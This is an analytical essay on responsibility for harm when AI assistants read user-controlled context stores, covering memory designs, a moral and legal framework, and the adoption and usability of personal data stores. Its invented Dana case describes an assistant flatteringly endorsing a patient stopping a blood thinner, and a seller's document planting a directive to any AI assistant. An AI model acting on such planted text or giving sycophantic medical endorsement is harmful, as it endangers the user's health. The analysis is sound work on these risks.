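# Who is responsible for an AI assistant that draws on a user's own data store

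## What it means for a user to supply an assistant's personal context

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational product that uses a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks for one person. Personal context is everything about that person that reaches the model: remembered facts, documents, preferences, and standing instructions, which are lasting directions for how the assistant should behave. The provider, the company that offers the assistant, now usually keeps this material on its own systems. Several projects aim to move it into a context store, which the user holds and opens to whichever assistants they choose. This would give people more say over their data, but it also raises a question of responsibility, because an assistant that gives dangerous advice after reading a user's store has in some sense acted on what the user supplied.

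A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Anything it should take into account has to be in its input, the text it processes before replying, so some program has to put it there. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, gives the example of a user who asks what to buy to get automatic flash metering for "my underwater photography setup." Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general checklist and leaves the user to match camera, housing and flash. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two models of flash, recommends a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes. OpenAI chose that example to promote its product, but the page also describes a failure, in which a user back home from Singapore asks for take-out that is still open tonight and an assistant with an outdated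 memory entry recommends restaurants in Singapore.

Differences this large explain why so many organizations care where context is stored. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) came out of a March 2026 workshop held by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon Web Services. It treats a personalized service as the product of context about a person and an algorithm that reasons over it. The report argues that the algorithm was scarce for most of the internet's history, but now that capable models are plentiful, whoever has the richest and most current picture of a person will offer the most valuable service. Context can also add to an assistant's influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, arguments tailored to people's circumstances moved them toward the AI's recommendation without any detectable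 change in how they rated the AI.

### Four arrangements

Most ways of giving an assistant personal context use memory software, which turns conversations into short stored entries (extraction) and later selects some of them for the model to read (retrieval). These arrangements differ in who keeps the entries and who runs the software.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the entries | Who selects what the model reads |
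|---|---|---|
| Provider memory | The provider | The provider's software |
| Export and import | Each provider, in its own copy | The new provider's software |
| Context store | The user, or a company that runs the store for the user | The store's memory software, the assistant, or both |
| Self-assembled assistant | Usually the user | Software that the user picked |

ChatGPT is an example of provider memory. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it decides which information is relevant to a reply. When the feature began in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has also drawn memories from past chats without any such request, and in 2026 OpenAI built a new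 memory system on top of it. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary omits some details, and the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply. These users supply the raw material and can object to the results, but it would be a stretch to say that they write what the model reads.

Users can move memories from one provider to another by exporting and importing them. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt to paste into the old assistant, asking it to list every memory it has, verbatim where possible. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts what it judges to be the key information and stores it as separate entries. Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, and Anthropic calls the feature experimental. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes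 a similar procedure and also lets users upload whole chat histories, which Google may use to train its models. Google does not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In both cases, the old provider's model writes the list and the new provider keeps a copy, while the user may hold the context only briefly during the transfer.

A context store stays in one place, and assistants connect to it. The simplest version is *me.md*, a draft protocol under which a person keeps a text file on their own machine, in their own words, and tells a trusted agent to read it. In The Next Web's *LLMs remember your code, not your life*, the engineer Tetsuya Wakita describes a more elaborate store that he uses every day. His notes are plain text files in a private repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service. Claude's web, phone and desktop versions read and write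 the same notes through one server that uses the Model Context Protocol. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* compares that protocol to USB-C because it gives assistants a common way to connect to calendars, email, files and other outside tools.

Wakita holds his archive in the sense that he can copy all of it and leave at any time, which no provider memory allows so easily, but the files sit on GitHub's servers. He adds that Google Docs or Notion would work equally well. If a user kept notes in Google Docs and connected them to Gemini, Google would run both the context store and the assistant. The user would have more control over the text than with ordinary provider memory, but Google would see about as much.

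The user of a self-assembled assistant also chooses the model, the program that runs it and the memory software. *Memory as Asset* (Pan, Huang and Yang, 2026) divides existing memory systems into local ones, which preserve the user's ownership but tie the memory to a single agent, and centralized ones, which store it on a company's cloud. In Wakita's view, a user who picks a centralized system has only exchanged ChatGPT's silo for a startup's. Local parts are harder to use. A writer for O'Reilly, the technology publisher, spent a year giving agents context from a collection of text files and found that the user had to be comfortable with version control and that the files were not readily available on a phone. Because no company offers the finished assistant, the user makes many of the design choices that a provider would otherwise make, although the model's developer still trained the model.

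### The path of one request

Shah, South and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, proposed the Human Context Protocol (HCP) as a common way for assistants to access a data store that the user controls. Another version of their paper, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, gives the main design principles: the store keeps preferences in ordinary language, the user chooses which parts to share, and every assistant must prove its identity and can lose its access. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which is working on a reference implementation, describes a server that sits between the assistant and the memory software. The server gives the assistant tools to define the schema (how the preferences are organized), search the preferences, and update them. HCP specifies these exchanges but not how the memory software works internally, so it can work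 with either a simple log of past conversations or an elaborate system with several kinds of memory.

The workshop report describes the system around such a server in more detail, dividing it into five components. A memory store keeps the entries, each with a date, a source and a level of confidence. A policy and authorization service checks permissions. A context router picks what to disclose. An audit subsystem logs every access and change. An interoperability interface lets assistants add, search, update and delete entries within their permissions.

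A single reply can therefore depend on the user, the provider, the developer of the model (often the same company as the provider), the store operator who runs the servers, whoever wrote the memory software, and anyone whose emails or documents end up in the store. In Wakita's case, the user wrote the server software himself, GitHub operates the store, and Anthropic is both provider and developer.

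Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a week of dinners. Her data store records that she is vegetarian, is on a tight budget, has fallen out with her sister, and takes a statin that grapefruit makes stronger.

**Authorization.** The user grants the assistant access to certain categories of entry, probably long before the request. When the assistant connects, it presents a digital credential called a token, and the policy service checks what the token covers. At this point the store operator can see which assistant is calling, but the provider has seen no entries. The user's earlier choices may already have settled the outcome. If the user gave access to "food" but not "health", the assistant will not learn about the statin.

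**Retrieval.** The assistant's model now writes a search, perhaps for dietary restrictions, and sends it through the interface to the memory software, which looks for matching entries. The result depends on both the search terms chosen by the provider's model and how the memory software matches entries. How much each side contributes varies by store. Wakita's store has no ranking of its own and the assistant has to navigate the notes itself, so most of the selection happens on the provider's side. The store operator can see the search. If there is a log, the user can check afterwards which assistant read which entries.

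The context router filters out whatever the task does not require. For a dinner plan, it should remove the quarrel with the sister but keep the statin, which depends on its software recognizing that grapefruit could interact with the drug. To choose well, the router has to process more than it releases. Stanford HAI reports that most memory systems now in use send this kind of work to models that other companies run, so the user's entries leave her control before anything is filtered out. The workshop's preferred remedy is to run the router with smaller models, on the user's device or in an environment she controls.

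The provider's system places the released entries in the model's input, next to the user's message and the provider's instructions, and the model generates a dinner plan. As New America points out, encryption doesn't protect the entries at this stage because the model has to process them as plain text. The provider can see the request, the released entries and the reply. The store operator doesn't have to see the reply, and the user sees the reply but not how much each entry influenced it.

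How much weight an assistant gives an entry depends partly on the system's design. Wakita's server treats the notes it retrieves as data, not instructions, so that a command hidden in a note is less likely to steer the assistant. But a file that follows *me.md* may contain the line "Ask me before you send anything to anyone," which the user writes so that agents will obey it. The same sentence can therefore be an instruction in one system and information in another, and the user who wrote it may not know how a given system will treat it.

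**Writing back.** While discussing the dinners, the user mentions that she has given up dairy. Under HCP, the assistant can call the update tool to record this. In the workshop's design, the remark first becomes a candidate entry with a note of its origin, and a later step merges it with older entries, summarizes them, and resolves contradictions. The report requires this step to keep what the user declared separate from what a model inferred, and requires that users be able to see and correct the inferences. *me.md* is stricter. An agent may only propose an entry, which does not become memory until the user agrees, and a refusal stays in force. Wakita allows assistants to create and overwrite notes but never to delete them, and he can roll back any change. These rules matter a good deal for responsibility. Under *me.md*, the user has at least approved every line, while looser rules may let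 her store fill up with sentences she has never read, even though she holds it and can erase it at any time.

OpenAI notes that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT prevents future access but does not delete past conversations that used the app's content. Similarly, a user who withdraws an assistant's access to a context store should not expect that alone to take back what the provider has already received.

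### Four senses of "answering for"

If the assistant's reply does harm, saying that someone "answers for" the harm can mean that they caused it, that they are to blame for it, that they owe compensation, or that it was their job to prevent it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes similar senses, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and sets out conditions for each.

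Causing an outcome is the least demanding kind of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count an actor as a cause if their contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By that test, a bad reply usually has several causes. Without the user's entry, the remaining conditions might not have been enough to produce the reply. They might also not have been enough if the model had a stronger tendency to question the entry. The person who wrote the entry and the company that set the model's tendencies can therefore both have caused the reply.

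To be blamed, an actor must also have been a cause of the outcome, been able in practice to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. To deserve resentment or punishment, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an ordinary standard of care. A user who did not know that an entry existed will generally fail the foresight condition, whatever her rights over the store.

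Compensation is a legal matter, and its conditions depend on the branch of law. For negligence in common-law countries, the injured person has to show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covered. Porter and colleagues also mention strict liability for defective products, breach of contract, and vicarious liability, under which an employer typically pays for an employee's wrong. A party can owe money under some of these rules without being morally to blame.

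A duty to prevent harm comes with a role, such as engineer, doctor or provider, and exists before anything goes wrong. It should be clear, suited to its context, achievable in practice and compatible with the actor's other duties. Porter and colleagues give the example of a driver who must take over instantly from an automated vehicle, which a person cannot reliably do even if a rule requires it. Anyone who would make users responsible for checking their own data stores has to show that users can do this.

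On this account, an actor must have been a cause of harm to be to blame for it, but being a cause is never enough. People easily forget this when one human is closest to the accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. Writers on automation call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the impact, or a "liability sink" where the burden is legal. People could easily put a user who holds a context store in the same position. Porter and colleagues, in line with the dominant view in law and philosophy, hold that AI systems are neither moral agents nor legal persons, so on their view the assistant itself cannot take the blame.

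### The argument in four premises

The case for holding the user responsible can be put as follows:

1. The user controls the context store.
2. The contents of the store are the user's own.
3. Those contents, and not the provider's design, explain the assistant's behavior.
4. Whoever controls what explains a harm answers for it, and others do not.

The user, not the provider, would then be responsible for any harm an assistant causes after drawing on the user's data store.

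The people who design these stores do not draw that conclusion. Stanford HAI calls for a clear allocation of liability among the parties and warns against "shifting risk onto users." But the proposals are written in terms of ownership, control and user governance, which makes the conclusion easy to draw, and ordinary cases support it up to a point. A client who gives an accountant false figures has little reason to blame the accountant when the tax return is wrong. If a store works like the client's figures, the provider would seem to be in the accountant's position.

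Each premise uses a word with more than one meaning. A user may "control" a store because she can delete it, knows what is in it, or determines which entries the model reads. The path of the dinner request showed how much these can differ. The contents may be her "own" because she possesses them, like a letter someone sent her, or because she wrote them. The argument works only if each word keeps the same strong meaning throughout. If the user merely has legal title to the files and can delete them, the first two premises are true only in a weak sense that gives little support to a finding of blame.

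The difficult part of the third premise is "and not the provider's design." If a reply would have been different without a certain entry, it follows only that the entry was one cause among others. For the premise to hold, the entries must explain the behavior without reference to the design. In the fourth premise, the words "and others do not" are what would release the provider, since someone could accept that users answer for what they control and still hold the provider answerable as well. The kind of answerability also has to be specified, because the premise may be plausible for blame but not for compensation, or the reverse.

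### An invented case: Dana

In this invented case, Dana takes a blood thinner that her doctor prescribed after a clot in her leg. She has a context store on a rented server and has given a commercial assistant permission to read her health notes and standing instructions. The entries include these: she takes the blood thinner and dislikes the bruising; her doctor has agreed she can stop it in March; and the assistant should back her decisions and not argue with them. The entry about the doctor is false, because the doctor said only that they would review the medicine in March.

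In March, Dana tells the assistant that she feels fine and is thinking of stopping. The assistant retrieves the entries, congratulates her on a clearly thought-out decision, and encourages her to go ahead without suggesting that she call the doctor first. She stops, and some weeks later a second clot puts her in the hospital.

The case has four variants, which differ only in how the false entry and the instruction to back her decisions got into the store. The wording of the entries, the model, the provider's instructions and the reply are the same in all four.

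- **Variant A.** Dana typed both herself. She had misread a letter from the clinic, and she was tired of being second-guessed.
- **Variant B.** The assistant inferred both from earlier conversations and saved them. Dana had mentioned the March appointment hopefully, and she had seemed pleased whenever the assistant agreed with her. She never saw the entries.
- **Variant C.** Dana told the assistant that she could stop in March, and corrected herself the next day. She also once asked it to back her up in a dispute with her landlord. When the memory software condensed these conversations, it kept the mistake, dropped the correction, and turned a request about the landlord into a general rule.
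- **Variant D.** Both came from someone else's document. Dana had saved a "personal health plan" that a seller of supplements had filled in for her, and the text included a line about her doctor's agreement and a direction to any AI assistant to support her choices.

Variant A is the most favorable to the argument. Dana controls the store in every ordinary sense and wrote the entries herself, so the dispute is over the third and fourth premises: whether her words explain the reply when the provider's model was so prone to agree with them, and whether her part in it excuses the provider's. The second premise is also doubtful in B and C, because the assistant composed the entries in B, and in C Dana's own statements were turned into something she would have rejected. The first premise is weaker in both too, because she could have deleted the entries but had no particular reason to look for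 them. Variant D adds a seller who wanted to influence the assistant. The seller wrote the words, Dana chose to save the file, and the provider's system treated a stranger's sentence as her instruction.

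## How widely personal data stores have been adopted

The argument about responsibility starts with a user who controls a context store. Stores made for AI assistants are too new to have much history, but companies, researchers and governments offered personal data stores well before today's chatbots. In these stores, people keep their own data and permit services to use it. How widely people adopted and used them is the best available evidence of what having a store means in practice for an ordinary user.

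"Adoption" can refer to accounts opened, regular use, or people making their own sharing decisions. A count of accounts includes everyone who signed up once, and sometimes people whose bank or government signed them up. Regular use means that people come back, or that services keep drawing on the store for them. The third sense is more demanding because people must choose which service sees what, understand the choice, and be able to refuse without losing what they came for. A person can use a store every day under permissions that another party set, or make one careful decision and never return.

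For responsibility, the sharing decisions matter most. Blame, on Porter and colleagues' account, requires choice and foresight, and neither follows from having an account.

### Solid

Solid is a technical specification for personal data stores, which it calls pods. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, leads the project, and his company Inrupt sells software based on it. Applications that follow Solid store data in the user's pod instead of on their own servers, so a user could in principle switch applications and keep the same data.

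The most specific usage figures come from a message to a web standards group by Carvalho (2024), who had hosted pods for the public. He recalled that his service, which he described as the first and largest of its kind, ran for about two and a half years and drew between 50,000 and 100,000 sign-ups. It had fewer than 100 daily active users, or fewer than one in 500 registered users.

This is one host's recollection, and Carvalho warned that he was not the best person to ask for exact numbers. Daily activity can also understate a store's usefulness, since the store could be working in the background while its owner never opens it. But Carvalho described people trying the service, running into bugs, especially in the login system, and leaving. He gave no figure for sharing decisions, though people who could not log in reliably cannot have been making many. He also did not know the numbers for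 Inrupt, which was working mostly for large organizations.

Dodds (2024), in *Confused by SOLID*, looked for a paid pod host that was past the experimental stage and found none. The experimental pods he tried had no mobile app and no easy way to import the data he cared about, such as bank transactions and photos. He could give an application access to a whole file but not to his email address alone, and he could not grant access for just one day. He concluded that a pod offered him no more than Dropbox or Google Drive already did. By his account, even a conscientious user would have struggled to make a considered decision about sharing, because each application decided what went into the shared files.

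A commenter who had joined Inrupt in 2018 replied with a more bitter account. He had expected the company to win over developers, then build useful things for ordinary people, and only then look for a way to make money from it. Instead, he wrote, it made a server for corporate clients its main product, which left outsiders little reason to build anything. He had quit and was plainly unhappy about how it ended, so this is one side of a dispute, but it fits Carvalho's estimate of perhaps 100 developers in the whole Solid ecosystem.

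Two British public bodies also tried pods. The BBC's research department built prototypes in which a pod held a person's viewing and listening history from several services. The National Health Service in Greater Manchester worked with Inrupt on pods for people with dementia, whose carers often lack information that someone else has. Neither project appears to have grown into a service for the general public. Researchers recruit the participants in such trials and give them specific tasks, so even good figures would be little evidence that people would use pods unprompted. In dementia care, a relative may well decide what to share, rather than the patient.

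### Flanders

The government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking northern region of Belgium, set out to offer every citizen a personal data store. It founded a company, Athumi, which launched in May 2023. According to Belga News Agency's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi*, citizens would be able to choose which data they shared, with which organizations and for how long. Athumi would supply the technology but not deal with citizens directly. They would get their "data vaults" through itsme, an existing identity app. Computable, a technology magazine, reported that Flanders was investing 20 million euros and expected the company to break even by 2026. The region's minister-president, Jan Jambon, called it a first for Europe and even the world.

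The plan depended on public bodies being willing to use the vaults. For *Citizen-Centric Personal Data Storage in The Public Sector*, Vandercruysse, D'Hauwers and Bourgeus (2023) approached 135 public bodies, from large municipalities to federal agencies, and carried out 13 expert interviews. About nine in ten of the organizations declined to take part, most often because their own IT was not mature enough or because they used little personal data in their core work. Although the system barely existed at the time, the officials interviewed expected the vaults to make data easier to reuse within government, let agencies offer services before citizens applied for them, and build trust. They worried about money, staff and citizens who are uncomfortable with digital tools.

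The pods were first used live with Randstad, a staffing company. Athumi's *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024) describes how a job applicant could consent to share a certified digital copy of a diploma with a recruiter for a single application. The applicant makes a real decision about sharing data, but it is a narrow one, prompted by the recruiter. The report's headline figures are 5,332 connected companies and 913,000 data transactions, not the number of people who shared a diploma this way. Athumi's platforms also include one that gives excavation crews the locations of cables and pipes and another that supplies documents for property sales, neither of which requires a citizen to open a pod.

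By June 2026 the business side had grown considerably. *Sovereign Data Spaces* (De Vidts and Van Den Brande, 2026), a slide presentation by Athumi's chief executive and its chief technology officer, reported 13,396 connected organizations and more than 23 million transactions, again without a count of citizens. It put the benefits at 86.8 million euros, with 72.1 million going to the private sector, 14.7 million to the public sector, and no figure for citizens. One slide calls pods "not a silver bullet," and the next calls them a powerful building block. The presentation is also unclear about who controls the pods. One diagram places the pod between the organization that has the data and the one that wants them, with the consumer controlling a lock on each side, but other slides refer to "gov controlled pods" and "media sector controlled pods."

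Four months later the Belgian newspaper De Tijd was much more critical. According to its summary in Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026), Athumi still had no vault ready after three years and tens of millions of euros in starting capital, and its losses were growing. This seems to contradict Athumi's claim to have had pods in production since 2023. Both can be true if De Tijd means the general-purpose vault that the government promised to everyone, which is much more than a way of sending diplomas to recruiters.

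Many Flemings use government websites. The Flemish government (Vlaamse overheid) counted an average of 1,471,957 unique users in 2024 for the system that controls access to its online applications. People log in to these applications because they need something from them, and most had no such need for a data vault.

### Three British ventures

Private ventures had worked on the same problem for longer. Mydex, a British community interest company founded in 2007, offers individuals an encrypted store that public services and charities can connect to. The Hub of All Things came out of British university research and gave each user a small personal server. The digi.me app gathered copies of a person's records into cloud storage they already had, such as a Dropbox account, so the company did not have to hold the data.

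These three designs differ in who runs the hardware. All became working products, but none became a usual way for people to deal with their banks, shops or doctors. Account totals are an especially poor measure of adoption for ventures like these, because a charity or employer can create accounts in bulk for its clients or staff. These people may value the service a great deal without having chosen where their data are stored.

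### Where laws, lenders and defaults bring the users

Data-sharing schemes in South Korea and India have far more users than Solid. Korean law entitles customers to have their banks, card companies and insurers send their records to a licensed "MyData" company, whose app shows all of a person's finances in one place. The service began in full in January 2022. By early 2024 the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, counted more than 100 million sign-ups, about twice the population, because it counted people once for each app they joined. They signed up mainly for a convenient view of their money. The records go to the company that runs the app, so customers direct a transfer of their data but don't get a data store of their own.

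In India, the central bank licenses companies called account aggregators to carry financial records from one institution to another with the customer's consent. The aggregators are not allowed to keep the records. Typically, a lender asks a loan applicant for bank statements, and the applicant approves a request that specifies the records, the purpose and the period. India's finance ministry reported in 2025 that more than 100 million people had linked their accounts.

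Each of these transfers involves a recorded decision by the person concerned, which Solid's sign-up figures can't show. But the lender writes the request, and an applicant who refuses may have to find the same statements on paper or do without the loan. Her choice is therefore less free than designers of personal data stores usually intend. Still, if she understands that she is trading six months of bank statements for a loan offer, her choice is more informed than the one most people make when they sign up for a website.

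Bluesky, a social network similar to early Twitter, has probably given more people something called a personal data server than any other project. The server stores a user's posts, likes and follows. Users can move to another host, or run the server themselves, and keep their followers. Bluesky counted about 40 million accounts in late 2025, nearly all of them on servers the company runs, because it puts new users there by default.

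Bluesky users who host their own data servers are a small minority and hard to count, because a server outside Bluesky's control may belong to one enthusiast or to a group that hosts thousands of people. Users also make few decisions about who may see what, because nearly everything on the server is public. Unlike users of other networks, Bluesky's users have the right to leave with their data and their audience, which gives the company some reason to treat them well even if hardly anyone leaves. But this right is limited evidence of control, because it gives users power over who hosts their data in the future and much less over what happens to it now.

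### Why earlier stores attracted so few users

Stanford HAI's workshop report, which proposes a new generation of personal data stores, attributes the poor uptake of earlier pods partly to the trouble of hosting them. That probably explains why so few people run a Bluesky server, but it cannot explain Carvalho's figures, because he did the hosting for his users and they still left.

A shortage of applications did more damage to adoption. A store becomes useful when services read from it and write to it, and Dodds could find few that did. One deterrent for developers, he pointed out, was that a pod could not search the data an application had stored, so a developer who needed search had to build a second database and take on its security and legal obligations. Another commenter on his post, who was building an application, found the login specification still in draft and thought that hosts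 were implementing it inconsistently. Carvalho blamed the login system for driving users away.

The applications are missing because companies have little incentive to build them. A company that lets its customers keep their data elsewhere gives up something valuable and gets little back until many other companies do the same. Vandercruysse and colleagues treat this as a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain if all moved together but whoever moves first loses. Similarly, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, argue that the largest platforms' data give them an edge over competitors, so they have the motive and the means to comply minimally when a regulator orders them to open up. Their example is Facebook, which at first gave outside developers open access, then restricted it as the value of the data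 became clear.

South Korea used legal obligations to get organisations to take part. In India, the central bank requires any regulated institution that wants to receive data through aggregators to supply its own data as well. Flanders relied mainly on persuasion. Its government could pay for the infrastructure, but a data vault is of little use to a citizen until employers, insurers and town halls accept the data in it.

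The remaining explanation, that most people had no everyday need for a store, best fits the pattern of successes and failures. Koreans wanted to see their money in one place, Indian borrowers wanted loans, and Bluesky's users wanted somewhere to post. In each case, the data arrangement came with the service they wanted. Solid's users had to want the arrangement itself, or at least wait for the applications that would make it worthwhile. Stanford HAI makes the related point that having to update a store deliberately imposes a "usability tax" on users, and that the contents go stale when they stop.

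These explanations are hard to separate. People tolerate a buggy login when they badly want the service behind it, and developers fix bugs sooner when many users complain. No case varied one factor while holding the others fixed, so the ranking here is a judgment based on a handful of examples. Still, it suggests that a new kind of store would have to offer something that people want to do nearly every day and that goes noticeably better with their own data.

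### Whether assistants supply the missing need

Supporters of context stores believe that assistants will lead more people to adopt them. Stanford HAI gives two reasons. People can now add to a store by talking, which makes it much less work to fill. Assistants also increasingly carry out tasks across several applications, and a shared store saves people from explaining themselves again to each one.

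Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea. Fifteen participants downloaded the data that Amazon, Google and Twitter had on them and gave de-identified versions to agents running on Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, an agent used a year of a person's history to rank a list of products by how likely the person was to buy them in the next three months. Each list mixed the person's later purchases with 40 other items from related categories. Across 351 lists, an agent given only Amazon data ranked at least one later purchase in the top five 86.6 percent of the time. Adding Google searches, shopping activity and YouTube history raised this rate, called Hit@5, to 90.0 percent.

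| Measure | One platform's data | With data from other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: a real purchase in the top five (Hit@5) | 86.6 | 90.0 |
| Amazon: share of real purchases found in the top five (Recall@5) | 60.1 | 63.9 |
| YouTube: suggestions the person would watch | 53.3 | 61.6 |
| YouTube: same, for interests not yet shown on YouTube | 45.3 | 58.3 |

With the gain of 3.4 points, the agent missed entirely in 10.0 percent of cases instead of 13.4, or about a quarter less often. The effect was larger in the YouTube task, in which participants judged suggestions without knowing what data lay behind them. Within that task, it was largest for speculative suggestions, outside what the person already watched. This makes sense, since a person's viewing history already covers her settled tastes, and her purchases and searches are more likely to reveal new ones.

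Wang and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept, and the results support less than the paper's title might suggest. The experiment compared an agent with more data to the same agent with less. It did not include Amazon's own recommendation system, which learns from millions of other customers, so it does not establish that a user with an agent can beat Amazon. All 351 lists came from 15 people. The paper reports the purchase results as statistically significant, but lists from one person tend to resemble each other, and a test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty. The extra data also made the input larger, and the paper leaves open how to separate the value of combining data across platforms from the value of having more data.

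Nobody measured demand, which is the larger gap in the evidence on adoption. The participants requested exports from several companies and set up an agent because they were in a study. Wang and colleagues raise the objection that most users will not go to this trouble for an uncertain benefit, and they acknowledge that sending everything to one AI provider could give that provider a fuller picture than any platform had before. They reply that both are temporary tooling problems. They expect models to run on people's own devices, with protected servers for heavier work, and exporting data to become as easy as syncing photos, which once required a cable.

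Photo syncing became effortless when companies such as Apple and Google took it over, and most people now keep their pictures wherever the phone puts them. If context stores follow the same course, they could become very widely used while the proportion of users who make their own decisions stays small. Local models would reduce what the provider sees, but someone other than the user would still usually choose the default settings.

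The closest thing to a market test of personal data stores is the use of tools that move memories between assistants. Google's *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026) promoted the company's import tool in November. Shanklin's *Here's How To Switch From ChatGPT To Claude Without Losing Any Information* (2026) found Anthropic's tool simple for users who know where to look. Neither company appears to have published how many people have used its tool, how much they imported, or whether they checked what they imported.

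The two companies built these tools, which suggests they think people dislike starting over. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a company trying to win customers from a rival would build an import tool even if only a few customers cared. A large number of imports would still not count as adoption of personal data stores, because the memories end up with another provider.

The claim about a missing need therefore seems half right. Assistants give people a daily reason to want their context where an assistant can use it, which Solid never did. But provider memory meets that need with no effort from the user, inside a product she already has. A separate store has to offer something more, such as the freedom to use several assistants with the same context or to keep health notes away from a company she distrusts. Some people want these things very much, like Wakita, the engineer who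 wrote his own memory server, but it is not known whether many do. Useful evidence would be the number of people who still have a store after six months, have connected a second assistant to it, and have turned down at least one request.

### What this means for the premise of control

Most people who use AI assistants today have no personal data store, so the premise that the user controls the store doesn't apply to them. Those who do have one are mostly enthusiasts and engineers. The premise is almost literally true for Wakita, but it would be a mistake to treat him as the model for a future in which stores come preinstalled.

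If stores do spread, the record suggests that people will get them as Korean, Indian and Bluesky users did, through an institution that hosts the data, writes the requests or sets the defaults. Suppose that Dana's context store had come with her health insurance. The insurer picked the store operator, an assistant filled the store from her conversations, and she tapped "allow" during registration because the app would not open otherwise. She would appear in every adoption figure. She would also have a right to read, correct and delete each entry, and someone might later cite that right to argue that she had controlled what the assistant read.

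People can delegate a task and still keep control of it. They control their money through banks, and a patient who asks a trusted relative to manage her records has made a choice that deserves respect. But a bank's customer gets statements she can understand and can expect the bank to follow her orders. She gets much less from a delegate who answers to someone else, such as an app run for a lender. People arguably also bear some responsibility when they neglect their rights. Someone who can easily check her store and knows that checking matters, but never does it, is in a different position from someone who had no way to check.

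How far a user can be blamed for not checking depends on how easy checking is. Adoption figures cannot settle that, but they do show that having an account or using it daily is not enough to prove that a user controlled her store in the sense that blame requires. Proving that takes evidence about what the particular user chose, what the system showed her when she chose it, and what she would have lost by refusing.

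## Whether people can manage a store and its permissions

A user may want to look after their context store and still be unable to. Effective control means being able to see what the store contains, correct it, delete from it, limit who reads it, and learn how an assistant used it. The table applies these five abilities to the false entry in Dana's store, which says her doctor agreed that she could stop her blood thinner in March.

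| Ability | What Dana could do | How a settings screen can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| See | Find the entry about her doctor | It displays a summary that omits the entry |
| Correct | Change it to "we will review this in March" | The old version stays in the store beside the new one |
| Delete | Remove it so that it no longer affects replies | The conversation it came from survives elsewhere |
| Limit | Let a health assistant read it, but not a shopping assistant | One switch covers everything |
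| Learn of use | Find out that the advice to stop drew on it | The list of sources is incomplete |

A permission screen mainly helps people limit who reads the store. Dana could choose every setting sensibly and still never learn that the entry was wrong. The other abilities matter more directly to blame, which depends on what she could have foreseen and prevented.

### Sharing one diploma

The Flemish scheme for sending diplomas to recruiters involves about the simplest permission a vault can have, which is to share one document with one recipient for one purpose. In *Solid-Enabled Personal Online Data Stores*, Theys, Haegemans and colleagues (2024) watched 10 people try it. Each participant applied for a job on the website of Randstad, a staffing company, and had to attach an official digital copy of their diploma. The site sent them to My Citizen Profile, a government portal, where they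 logged in, agreed to create a vault, authorized Randstad to request documents from it, and picked the diplomas to share. Participants thought aloud, and an interviewer asked questions when they hesitated.

The researchers traced the difficulties to three factors: people's existing expectations of a vault; their fears, which trust in a brand calmed; and a process that was harder to explain than to use. None of the participants had used a vault before, and several pictured something like Dropbox or Google Drive. They worried about giving away more than the diploma. One wondered whether the recipient could also see the code she had entered in itsme, the identity app.

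These worries had little effect on what participants did, because they knew and trusted Randstad. They generally skimmed the explanations without questioning the request. One said, "If I have to stop and understand what's written, then you've lost me." Participants who did not know the government portal read its screens more carefully and asked more about security.

Afterward, most participants called the process easy and useful, but many had lost track of who was doing what. They had seen four brands: Randstad, My Citizen Profile, itsme, and the Data Utility Company, which supplied the vault. The interface described the WebID, an identifier that links a person to their vault, as the vault's "unique address," and participants took this to mean a street address, an email address or a web link.

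People could therefore grant a permission without being able to describe it, which makes a recorded click weak evidence that they understood the request. Relying on a familiar company instead of reading everything is still often sensible. The task also covered only granting access, so no one had to correct or delete a record, or check later what Randstad had read.

All 10 participants were women recruited through one Randstad branch, and they tried a single task. Theys and colleagues defend the sample size with a standard estimate from usability research. If a problem affects 31 percent of users, the chance that at least one of 10 participants runs into it is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 98 percent. For a problem that affects one user in 20, the same formula gives only 40 percent. The test was a good way to find common difficulties, but not to measure how common they are.

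### Trying a prototype and reading about one

*Understanding User Perceptions of Personal Data Stores* (Theys, Mechant and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Ghent University and the Belgian research institute imec, had more hopeful results. It began with a survey of 2,335 people in Flanders. Each read a description of one or two uses for a personal data store: job matching, streaming recommendations, a financial overview, or sharing health data with a doctor. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to use it and ticked the types of data they would share.

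The team then built a clickable mock-up of all four uses, and 17 people spent about an hour using it before answering the same questions. Because these 17 were all between 18 and 44, the researchers compared them with the 861 survey respondents under 45. The 17 rated every use higher than those respondents did.

| Use | Mann–Whitney U | z | Chance that a prototype user gave the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
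| Job matching | 4775.5 | 5.44 | 89% |
| Health | 4315 | 3.84 | 78% |
| Streaming | 3573.5 | 3.12 | 72% |
| Finance | 3770 | 2.93 | 71% |

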